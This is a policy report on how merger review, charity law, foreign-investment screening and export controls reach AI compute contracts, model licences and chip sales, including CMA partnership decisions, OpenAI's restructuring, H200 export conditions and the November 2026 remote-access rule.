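In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR Act) applies when one company acquires another's voting shares or assets in a deal worth more than a set threshold, which was $119.5 million in 2024 and changes every year. Both sides must notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days. If officials want to look more closely, they issue a "second request" for documents and information, and the parties cannot complete the deal until they have complied and a further waiting period has ended. The agencies must go to court to stop a deal, though companies often settle, restructure or give up first.

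In the year to September 2025, companies reported about 2,000 transactions and the agencies issued only 41 second requests, according to Mondaq's *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity And Divergence Under Second Trump Administration*. The agencies took enforcement action in 18 cases. Any advance-notice system for AI contracts would probably also have to pick out a few worrying deals from many harmless ones within a few weeks.

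The EU requires companies to notify the European Commission of large "concentrations" and wait for clearance before completing them. Concentrations are mergers and deals that give one company lasting control of another. A company has control if it can exercise decisive influence, even without a majority of the shares. Under the main turnover test, the companies must have a combined worldwide turnover of more than €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have a turnover of more than €250 million in the EU. Unlike the American agencies, the Commission can prohibit a deal or attach conditions to it without going to court first.

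Thresholds based on turnover can miss a young AI developer with valuable technology but few sales. Legal 500's *EU And UK Merger Control Trends Point To Greater Flexibility, Continued Scrutiny* (2026) explains that some national authorities in the EU can call in smaller deals for review, and that a dominant company's acquisition may be reviewed afterwards as an abuse of its position.

Notification is voluntary in the United Kingdom, but the CMA can investigate a deal after completion, order the companies to keep their businesses separate and eventually make them undo the deal. It has jurisdiction if two businesses "cease to be distinct" and the deal passes a size test. Businesses can cease to be distinct when one gains "material influence" over the other's policy, a lower bar than control. The main size tests since January 2025 have been whether the target's UK turnover exceeds £100 million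 (previously £70 million) and whether the companies together supply at least a quarter of some product or service in the country. The CMA looked at 881 mergers in 2025, formally or informally, but Legal 500 counts only 39 initial investigations and four in-depth ones.

### What an American filing contains

When a deal requires a filing in the United States, filers must attach the agreement, so officials receive it before it takes effect. Securities disclosure and most compulsory demands can't provide it that early.

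How much else companies must supply is in dispute. The FTC introduced a longer form in February 2025, and a federal court in Texas vacated it on 12 February 2026. By the FTC's own account, the form more than tripled the time and expense of filing. The court found that the agency had not shown the longer form to be "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether an acquisition broke antitrust law, according to National Law Review's *District Court Vacates Rule Substantially Revising HSR Premerger Notification Form* (2026). The agencies have gone back to the old form but still accept the longer one. National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers* reports that an appeals court has put the FTC's appeal on hold until 31 December while officials consider public comments. In August the agencies were aiming to propose a new rule by the end of the year, according to Mondaq's *US M&A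 Activity* (2026).

The HSR Act limits the form to information that is "necessary and appropriate" for antitrust review. The FTC could add a question about who may suspend a training run or how a licensee protects model weights only if it showed that the answers would help officials decide whether a deal might violate the antitrust laws. The Texas court expected evidence for claims of that kind.

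Congress can, however, require companies to send their filings to other agencies. A defence law for 2024 requires some companies to give a copy to the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). The department began requiring these copies in February 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *The HSR rollercoaster* (2026). An agency with expertise in AI could in principle receive filings in the same way. Without such a law, the HSR Act's confidentiality rule would limit its access to them. Even for the Department of War, the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) raises the possibility of asking companies to waive that rule.

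### Why most AI contracts fall outside

A compute contract lets a developer use machines that the supplier continues to own or control. Neither company acquires the other's shares or business, so there is normally nothing to report. The same is normally true of a non-exclusive model licence, because the developer keeps the model and can license it to others. Anthropic is buying a service from Amazon, so its commitment of more than $100 billion would not normally be reportable, even though it is hundreds of times the HSR threshold.

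Exclusivity can affect whether a deal must be notified, because an owner who lets only the licensee exploit a technology commercially has in substance sold it. Exclusive terms can also attract an ordinary antitrust investigation where no merger has taken place, so competition law gives AI companies a reason to avoid them. In PYMNTS's *Regulators Target the Fine Print Behind AI Power Plays*, two Morgan Lewis lawyers said that exclusivity clauses in cloud partnerships were drawing particular attention, and one advised companies to limit such clauses by duration, product or type of customer.

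Buying shares can also bring a partnership under merger control. A cloud company that buys enough voting stock in a developer must file unless an exemption applies, such as the one for passive investors with less than 10 per cent. It can postpone the filing by buying securities that carry no votes until converted into shares. Amazon made its early investments in Anthropic through convertible notes. The FTC objects that such deals may not come up for review until conversion, when they may already have harmed competition.

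Splitting a deal into parts is risky because the government may treat them as one deal. In a case that ended in November 2026, a maker of heart valves paid $115 million, just under the filing threshold, for a company developing a new device and agreed to invest another $25 million in the seller. The government argued that the investment was part of the price. The two companies denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $12 million, which National Law Review describes as the largest penalty ever for failing to file. An AI partnership that spread payments for shares and exclusive rights over several documents could face the same argument, but including an ordinary cloud contract would not by itself make that contract an acquisition.

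### When a licence counts as an acquisition

The United States already treats some licences as acquisitions. For years FTC staff regarded an exclusive patent licence as a purchase if the owner handed over all the rights to "make, use, and sell" the invention. Drug companies then began to keep one of these rights. A company might license a drug exclusively to a partner but go on manufacturing it for that partner, and under the old test neither company had to notify the government of the deal.

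The FTC closed the gap with a rule now at 16 CFR 801.2(g). FTC's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (2013) replaced the old test for pharmaceutical patents with one that asks whether the owner has transferred "all commercially significant rights". The owner has done so if only the licensee may use the patent commercially, either as a whole or for a particular field of treatment or disease. The rule still covers the deal even if the owner keeps the right to manufacture for the licensee and "co-rights" to help develop and market the drug. An exclusive distribution agreement remains exempt because the distributor can only sell the product, and the owner keeps the commercially significant rights to the patent.

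The drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, sued because the rule applied only to that industry. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge in *Pharmaceutical Research v. FTC* (2015). Judge Edwards wrote that nothing in the HSR Act clearly prevented the FTC from dealing with a problem in the industry where it had found it. The FTC had good evidence that the problem was in the drug industry, since all 66 filings it had received for exclusive patent licences over five years concerned pharmaceuticals.

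Two facts weaken the ruling as a precedent for AI. PhRMA never disputed that the licences were acquisitions of assets, so the court did not have to decide whether they were. The judges also relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. But the HSR Act expressly allows the FTC to define the Act's terms, so a carefully reasoned rule for another industry might well survive.

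An AI version of the rule could apply when a developer gives one company the sole commercial use of a model, perhaps in a single field such as medicine or defence. The FTC would probably have to cover more than patents, because developers protect model weights largely by keeping them secret. But the rule would cover few of the contracts that matter for safety. Microsoft's licence from OpenAI is no longer exclusive, and Amazon's offering of Claude through its Bedrock service looks more like distribution than a transfer of all valuable rights. A developer could give copies of a dangerous model to ten companies without triggering a test based on exclusivity.

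### Deals that combine a licence with hiring

In some AI deals, which lawyers call "acquihires", the buyer hires a company's founders and research team and pays for a non-exclusive licence to its technology, but does not buy its shares. The company continues to exist but loses most of what made it a competitor. In March 2024, Microsoft hired almost all the staff of the developer Inflection AI, including its chief executive, and took a non-exclusive licence to its intellectual property. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), the parties to such deals argue that the deals need no clearance because no shares or productive assets change hands.

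Critics see the deals as a way around merger review. US senators have called them "de facto mergers", and FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that his agency was examining whether companies had structured them to avoid filing. In its request for comments two months later, the FTC reported a rise in unreported transactions that had "the practical effect of eliminating a market participant". The agency is considering new rules for acquihires and certain non-exclusive licences. As of late November, the law firm Mayer Brown knew of no US enforcement action against an acquihire.

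Drafting such a rule would be difficult. Davis Polk warns in *Antitrust agencies request public comment new changes HSR form and reporting* (2026) that it could cover many everyday business deals unless the agencies define the new categories carefully. Software companies routinely grant non-exclusive licences, and most companies hire from competitors. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, objects to any expansion through informal guidance. Hedger (2026) argues in *HSR Comments of NetChoice on Docket ID FTC 2026 0298 0001* that the agencies would need a full rulemaking with economic analysis and close attention to the statute.

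The FTC could limit the rule to licences that come with the transfer of most of a company's technical staff. This would answer much of the industry's objection and cover a deal like Inflection's. It would exempt nearly all ordinary model licences, including those that let a customer run a frontier model on its own machines.

### The British partnership decisions

The CMA has examined five AI partnerships under merger law and published its conclusion on each. Because material influence is a low threshold, these cases show how close merger control can come to covering ordinary commercial contracts.

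| Partnership and date of decision | Question | What decided it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral AI, May 2024 | Did Microsoft gain material influence? | A €15 million investment, convertible into less than 1 per cent of the shares; compute and distribution terms that gave Microsoft too little leverage | No merger to review |
| Microsoft and Inflection AI, September 2024 | Was hiring a team and licensing its technology a merger, and did it harm competition? | Microsoft took on the core team and its know-how, with a licence to use the technology; Inflection was a weak competitor | A merger, but cleared |
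| Amazon and Anthropic, September 2024 | Was the deal large enough to review? | Anthropic's UK turnover was not above £70 million, and the companies' combined share of supply was under a quarter | No jurisdiction; influence left undecided |
| Alphabet and Anthropic, November 2024 | Did Google's parent gain material influence? | Shares without votes; cloud and distribution agreements that left Anthropic free to use others | No merger to review |
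| Microsoft and OpenAI, March 2025 | Had Microsoft moved from material influence to control? | Influence dating from 2019; OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft for computing power | No new merger to review |

The Inflection decision is the most useful precedent for licences. The CMA treated a team of employees, their know-how and the right to use their former company's technology as a business that Microsoft had acquired. It did so even though the licence was non-exclusive and Inflection continued to exist. The European Commission also took an interest in the deal, but it lacked jurisdiction and never reached a decision.

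In the Microsoft–OpenAI case, the CMA considered OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's cloud as a possible source of control, because a developer that can train its models on only one company's machines has to take that company's wishes seriously, whatever its shareholders have agreed. In January 2025, while the inquiry was still open, the companies replaced Microsoft's exclusive right to supply new computing capacity with a right of first refusal. This made it harder to argue that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, and the CMA closed the case about six weeks later.

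An exclusivity clause or a broad right to cut off service can thus be evidence in a merger case as well as a concern for a safety reviewer. But the CMA was examining how much power one company had over another, not whether Microsoft should be able to stop a dangerous training run. If anything, a right to stop one would have strengthened the case for finding that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI. The CMA took almost 15 months from its first call for comments to reach a decision, and the partnership continued during that time. When it closed the case, it warned that its decision on jurisdiction did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

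The CMA did not order a change to any contract term in the five decisions. In four, it found that it had no merger to review, and in the fifth it found no competition problem.

### Could a competition authority impose a safety condition?

Competition authorities often clear mergers on conditions, some of which govern the companies' conduct for years. In October 2026, for example, the FTC proposed to let the advertising group Publicis buy LiveRamp, a data company, subject to limits on its conduct. The FTC had alleged that Publicis would be able to use LiveRamp to shut others out, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Competition Currents* (2026), and the conditions addressed that allegation. An authority that wanted a merged AI company to test its models before release would have to explain what harm to competition the testing would prevent.

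The best argument for attaching safety conditions to a merger is that safety is part of a product's quality. If two developers compete to offer the more secure model, a merger between them could weaken that competition, and a condition that preserved their security standards might be a legitimate remedy. A condition aimed at harm to outsiders, such as a ban on helping with weapons work, would be much harder to defend, because customers may not choose models on that basis. Competition can also make safety worse by pushing developers to release models early, so a merger that slowed them down might reduce the danger and still be unlawful.

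A testing duty would also be awkward to enforce. According to Mondaq, US agencies prefer structural remedies, such as the sale of a factory or subsidiary, to promises about future behaviour. A testing duty would be such a promise, and someone with technical knowledge would have to check for years that the company kept it.

The EU is rewriting its merger guidelines, but the changes don't solve this problem. On 30 April 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines to replace those of 2004 and 2008. The draft gives more weight to innovation, scale and resilience, and Weil expected only limited changes before the final text (*Scale on up*, 2026). In September the EU's competition chief promised more clarity on how environmental resilience could count in a merger's favour, according to Koenig's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* (2026). The review was still under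 way in November, with the final text due by the end of the year.

Companies might use the new guidelines to argue that a merger would make AI safer, for instance by pooling security staff. *Antitrust* (2026), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, points out that the legal test is still whether the deal would significantly impede effective competition. The guidelines also do not change which deals companies must notify, because the EU Merger Regulation sets those thresholds.

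British ministers can intervene in a merger on specified public-interest grounds, which include media plurality and the stability of the financial system. They can add a ground by order with Parliament's approval, and in 2020 they added one for the ability to deal with public health emergencies. A ground for AI safety would let ministers attach safety conditions to a merger, but it would not extend the law to compute contracts and licences that are not mergers.

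### The attorneys general and OpenAI

The clearest case in which officials let an AI company's deal proceed in return for safety commitments arose under charity law. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control, then sought to turn that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose.

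A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors if they give away its assets or abandon its mission, so state attorneys general sue on the public's behalf. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had authority over OpenAI because it was incorporated in Delaware. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had authority because OpenAI has its headquarters and charitable assets in California. OpenAI first planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after discussions with both offices. The offices then negotiated with OpenAI over the rest of the plan.

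On 28 October 2025, Jennings issued a statement that she did not object to the restructuring, and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. OpenAI's main commitments on safety and control were:

- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
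- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board but can observe its meetings.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The power to halt a release goes well beyond anything in the CMA's five decisions. The attorneys general could ask for it because OpenAI's charitable purpose concerns the effects of AI on humanity, and a restructuring that left nobody able to put safety ahead of profit would arguably have gone against that purpose. For much the same reason, an attorney general reviewing the sale of a nonprofit hospital can ask that it keep caring for poor patients.

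Few other developers could be reviewed this way. Google and Meta are ordinary companies, and Anthropic, although a public benefit corporation, has no charitable parent whose assets an attorney general could protect. The commitments also concern who makes decisions inside OpenAI, and they do not give the committee a right to stop a licensee from using a copy of a model it already holds.

State attorneys general will see more AI deals through merger law. According to A&O Shearman, Washington and Colorado already require copies of certain HSR filings, and California will from 2027. These laws inform the states about acquisitions but do not extend the charity-law powers that Jennings and Bonta used.

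### Foreign-investment review

Foreign-investment review comes closer to safety than merger control does, because its purpose is national security. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, reviews deals that give a foreign investor control of an American business. It also reviews some smaller investments in companies that handle critical technology, such as those that give the investor a board seat or access to non-public technical information. Most filings are voluntary, but investors must notify CFIUS of certain critical-technology deals at least 30 days before completion.

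CFIUS can approve a deal on condition that the parties sign a mitigation agreement. The agreement might keep source code away from the foreign investor, put a government-approved security officer in the company or require regular outside audits. It is a contract with the government, and breaching it carries penalties. T-Mobile paid $60 million for breaching the agreement it signed when it merged with Sprint, in a case that became public in 2024. A similar agreement could restrict who may handle a frontier model's weights. However, CFIUS could not use one for a wholly American partnership, or for a foreign customer that only rents computing power or uses a model over the internet, because neither involves a foreign investment.

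EU member states make the final decision on foreign investments. A revised framework will apply from 17 January 2028, and outright prohibitions remain rare, according to National Law Review's *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026).

The United Kingdom has gone further with its National Security and Investment Act 2021, which requires both British and foreign buyers to get approval before acquiring large stakes in companies in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. Ministers can also call in acquisitions of assets for review, including information and techniques. Gaining the right to use an asset is enough, so even a non-exclusive licence can qualify. In July 2022, the business secretary blocked a licence that would have let a Chinese company, Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, use the University of Manchester's vision-sensing technology. Ministers could probably use the same power to block a licence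 for a frontier model or impose security conditions on it, if they could show a risk to national security. However, the parties have no duty to notify the government of such a licence, so officials would first have to find out that it existed.

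## How do export controls reach contracts for chips and computing power?

A company needs an export licence to sell advanced AI chips to a buyer in China. An export licence is government permission to send controlled goods, software or technology abroad or to release them to foreign nationals. The seller has to describe the deal before shipping anything, and officials can refuse the licence or grant it with conditions. Export licensing is therefore closer than merger control to an advance review of how a contract affects security. American licensing also covers many chips made outside the United States, because their makers use American technology.

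### From licence condition to contract clause

The seller applies for a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department. The application identifies the buyer, any intermediaries, the company that will receive the chips and the final user, along with the quantity, value, technical details and intended use. The seller does not normally have to attach the contract, but exporters must keep contracts and related correspondence for five years and produce them if the bureau asks.

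The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can also review the application. They normally have 30 days to make a recommendation, and the government aims to settle each application within 90 days. If the departments disagree, the decision goes up through a series of committees and can reach the President.

Export licences often come with conditions, which may limit who can use the chips, forbid resale, require particular security measures or require the seller to report deliveries. The seller holds the licence, but many of the conditions concern what the buyer does, so the export regulations require the seller to inform the other parties in writing of the conditions that apply to them. Some licences also require a written acknowledgement. A careful seller will put the same conditions in the supply contract, so that it can stop deliveries or claim damages if the buyer breaks them. The seller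 may also need a flow-down clause to bind the buyer's own customers.

Officials can therefore determine part of a contract without drafting or even reading it. They have less control after delivery. The government can punish a violation and refuse further licences, but it cannot easily retrieve chips already running in a foreign data centre.

### The conditions for H200 sales to China

The most detailed public conditions apply to Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip from the generation before Blackwell, and to comparable products such as AMD's MI325X. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 per cent fee. The terms are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule that took effect on 15 January. Officials had previously presumed they would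 refuse such sales. They now decide case by case if the chip falls below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth and the seller certifies a list of facts or commits to do so before export. Without that certification or commitment, the presumption of denial still applies.

The table lists the main conditions. Nvidia has not published a supply contract for these sales, so the third column is an inference about what a seller would need from its buyer.

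| Condition | What the seller must show | Likely contract clause | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | An independent American laboratory will check the chips' performance before each shipment | Delivery depends on the laboratory's certificate | Stopping the export of stronger chips |
| Volume | Exports to China and Macau are at most half of US shipments of the same chip, by computing power, and will not delay US orders | Seller may postpone or reduce deliveries | Preserving the American lead and supply |
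| End use | No military, intelligence or weapons use, and no remote access for banned parties | Use restriction | Preventing military use |
| Customer checks | How the buyer screens its own customers | Duty to maintain the checks and share details | Preventing diversion |
| Remote users | Names of intended renters with ties to China, Macau, Russia, Iran or four other countries | Duty to disclose customers | Preventing diversion |
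| Model weights | A buyer that rents out the chips, or its customer, will not pass weights trained on them to undisclosed users without approval | Transfer ban, passed down to renters | Controlling the resulting models |
| Physical security | How the buyer protects the site | Security standard | Preventing theft and diversion |

The volume cap grows with American sales, so a company that had shipped a million chips of one type to American customers since launch could send up to half a million to China. Saif Khan, a former White House technology official, estimated that the rule would allow about two million chips, with roughly as much computing power as a typical American frontier developer owned at the time. He also expected the government to struggle to enforce the customer checks, according to The News International's *US formally approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*. The bureau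 has said it will routinely verify that certifications are accurate, using any method it considers appropriate.

The laboratory can choose a sample from a batch instead of testing every chip. It must be based in the United States and have no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press statement described the testing as a check on "performance and security", but the measurements named in the rule, such as processing speed and memory bandwidth, are all about performance. Nobody has to test the models that a buyer trains on the chips.

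The condition on model weights is unusual because it applies to what customers make with the chips. Read literally, it could stop a Chinese developer that trained a model on rented H200s from publishing the weights, since the seller could not have disclosed every future user in its application. The bureau may not have intended this, and it could authorise a release. But a condition on a chip sale could still restrict a model licence between two companies that never dealt with Nvidia.

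### Many approvals, few deliveries

The Bureau of Industry and Security approved sales quickly. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records, which are normally confidential. They list approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million chips.

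Some of the approved buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, are on the Department of War's list of Chinese military companies. The list and the export rules define military companies differently, so the approvals did not necessarily break those rules. A reviewer would still want to see what these buyers promised about military use.

The tables, dated 11 May, list the transactions as "Approved, not shipped". Ten Chinese companies had permission to buy up to 75,000 chips each by then but held back after guidance from their own government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Beijing reportedly worried that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities, because they had to pass through American territory so that the US government could collect its fee. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had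 reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

China approved the first deliveries of H200 chips to ByteDance and Tencent in August, under its own import licences. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the American rule, which opens case-by-case review only to users located in China or Macau and keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies elsewhere. A buyer's own government could require it to keep chips abroad when its American licence did not allow them there.

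By late November, Nvidia had reportedly said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, despite holding some licences. Because so few chips have been delivered, there is little evidence of whether buyers keep the promises the rule requires.

### Microsoft, G42 and the Gulf

Governments can also negotiate security terms for a particular partnership. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose past ties to China had worried American officials. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. The companies also gave the American and Emirati governments assurances in a binding agreement that the companies called the first of its kind.

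Microsoft has said in general terms that the assurances cover cybersecurity, physical security, export compliance, customer checks and responsible use of AI. G42 had also agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. Reuters reported in May 2024 that Microsoft could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London, so it would not have to rely on Emirati courts. This makes a private company largely responsible for enforcing terms that two governments wanted. Microsoft has reason to protect its technology, but it could also lose its investment and a large customer if it accuses G42 of a breach.

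The promise of responsible use suggests some concern with misuse. But the parties have not published the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell how it defines a prohibited use, whether G42 has to test anything or report accidents, who may inspect the data centres, or whether either government can demand an audit.

The US government later approved much larger shipments to the Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips. The department said both companies would have to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but it did not publish the full conditions.

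In July 2026 the department went further and let the Emirati government and approved companies receive advanced chips without individual licences. G42, its cloud business Core42 and American companies operating in the country, including Amazon and xAI, qualified, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The department cited Emirati help against Iran and the country's investment in the United States. Officials may keep the assurances they already have, but without a licence requirement for each sale, they lose a regular opportunity to ask for new ones.

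### When the chips stay put

A Chinese company can rent time on chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing any, because it sends its data there and gets the results back over the internet. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that Bureau guidance long treated this service as outside export control because the provider did not ship or transmit any controlled item to the user. Cloud companies had built their compliance systems on that understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

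Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as Washington tightened controls on sales to China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of the demand to data centres built to serve Chinese customers, but says some of the chips may have been smuggled on to China.

The bureau first dealt with Chinese companies that obtained chips for data centres abroad. In guidance of 31 May 2026, it confirmed that the licence requirement depends on where a company is headquartered, so a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence even when it operates in another country (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). Genuine data-centre operators could keep using chips they already had "until further notice" (Holland & Knight, 2026). The guidance did not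 settle how far a Chinese company could rely on chips rented from someone else.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires sellers to have a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. The computing power threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work among several linked sites.

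A data centre that buys chips to serve permitted customers needs a licence if it later rents capacity above a set threshold to Chinese customers. The rule treats this change of use as a new transfer of the chips, even though they have not moved. Data centres that already exceeded the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems used only to rank or recommend products and content are exempt if the seller reports the arrangement.

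The rule affects supply contracts most directly through its demands on sellers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a seller that ships without a licence must tell the recipient that it will need permission to switch to restricted use later and that it must follow the government's guidance on customer checks. The seller should also obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers and whether Chinese companies or individuals own or control any of them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the bureau will presume that the seller knew of the restricted use.

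A seller will therefore want a contractual right to this information and to advance notice of any change. These terms would go well beyond the customer checks in CoreWeave's filed contracts, where OpenAI and Meta give assurances only about themselves. The data centre's operator may also need to know whether a permitted customer is training a model for a Chinese company, because the rule covers indirect access.

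Nvidia has told customers that it will not sell to those who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report cited in Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. The figure matches a test that the bureau now says has applied since 2023. The bureau considers a data centre's chips to be "for" a Chinese company if that company remotely uses more than half of the centre's total computing power. It has advised companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. A company that does so would probably have to explain its past rental contracts, even if it believed they were lawful when it signed them.

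The government now requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for, because it sees a high risk of diversion there. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the seller sends the bureau monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exemption for pre-approved companies, but the bureau's summary lists only the other five countries.

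The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one. The bureau's lawyers could answer that the rule governs the use of exported chips, which existing law already covers. That argument is strongest when a licence is a condition of a new shipment and weaker when a foreign data centre signs a new customer. The bureau also distanced itself unusually far from the text. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with the drafting. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

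### Proposals to check cloud customers directly

The November rule applies only when chips have been exported, so it does not appear to cover a foreign company that rents machines inside the United States. An earlier proposal would have covered such rentals. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued that companies renting out large amounts of computing power should check their customers much as banks do. Providers would verify who was behind a big order, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government.

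Egan and Heim wanted the checks to apply only above a threshold of computing power, which officials would adjust as technology changed, so that they would not affect ordinary cloud users. They saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and suspend access at any time. They aimed to improve safety as well as export control, since reports from providers could warn officials of a sudden advance in AI capabilities, whoever made it.

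In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a version limited to foreign customers. It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identities of foreign account holders and the accounts' ultimate owners. Providers would also have had to make sure their foreign resellers ran similar checks, stop dealing with any that didn't, and certify their own procedures to the department every year.

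Providers would also have had to report transactions with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large model capable of aiding malicious cyber activity. The department planned to define the technical threshold later. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations on a very large cluster. Providers would have had to report within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it, and would have had another 15 days to answer any follow-up questions.

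The report would have identified the customer and given the estimated amount of computing, the expected start and end dates and details of how the customer trained the model and protected its weights. Providers could not have learned all of this from their own machines, so their contracts would have had to require customers to disclose it. The department could also have restricted or banned accounts from particular countries or customers.

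Comments closed on 29 April 2024, but the department does not appear to have issued a final rule. The instruction to collect training-run reports ended when President Trump revoked Biden's order. The identity checks had a separate basis in an order Trump signed in January 2021, so the department could have continued with them.

Congress has considered two narrower measures. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department license remote access to controlled items and penalise violations, which would settle much of the doubt about the November rule. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. It will lapse if the Senate does not do so before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

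The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before export. Sellers would have to tell the government if they learned that a chip had been moved to an unauthorised place or tampered with. The bill does not appear to have become law. A location check could show that a chip had left Malaysia for China, but it would not identify a customer renting the same chip over the internet.

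### What these terms would do about accidents

Most of these terms exist to keep computing power away from rival states and their armed forces. Officials ask where the chips are, who owns the customer and whether anyone could steal or resell the hardware. Some of the terms would also help prevent misuse. A provider that knows its customers is less likely to rent a large cluster to a criminal group under a false name, and model weights are harder to steal from a well-guarded data centre.

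The terms do little about accidents. None of the H200 conditions requires a buyer to test a model for dangerous abilities, report unexpected behavior or keep a way to shut the model down, so a Chinese laboratory could meet them all and still release an unsafe model. Under the 2024 proposal, officials would have learned from training-run reports that a large model was coming, but a foreign customer would not have had to show that the model was safe.

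The Commerce Department might be able to add such duties to a licence. The department has wide discretion to attach conditions on grounds of national security or foreign policy, and those grounds would cover a model that could help someone build a weapon. A condition about unreliable medical advice, for example, would be harder to justify. A foreign government might also object to Washington deciding how its companies test their models, particularly if, like China's, it is already reluctant to let them buy the chips.

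The department cannot use export licences to attach conditions to most of the largest American contracts. When CoreWeave supplies OpenAI with computing power from a data centre in the United States, neither company exports a chip, so neither has to apply for a licence.

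## Can a government decide who gets access to a model?

Export controls would cover many more AI contracts if each use of a model by a foreign national over the internet counted as an export. The Commerce Department took that position in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models down for all customers. Over the next 18 days, officials chose which organisations could regain access to one of them, and obtained safety promises from Anthropic before lifting the controls.

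### The June letters

The department acted through an is-informed letter, which tells a named company that it needs an export licence for specified items or transactions. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American exporters of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment about particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letters take effect without public rulemaking, and the government does not publish them.

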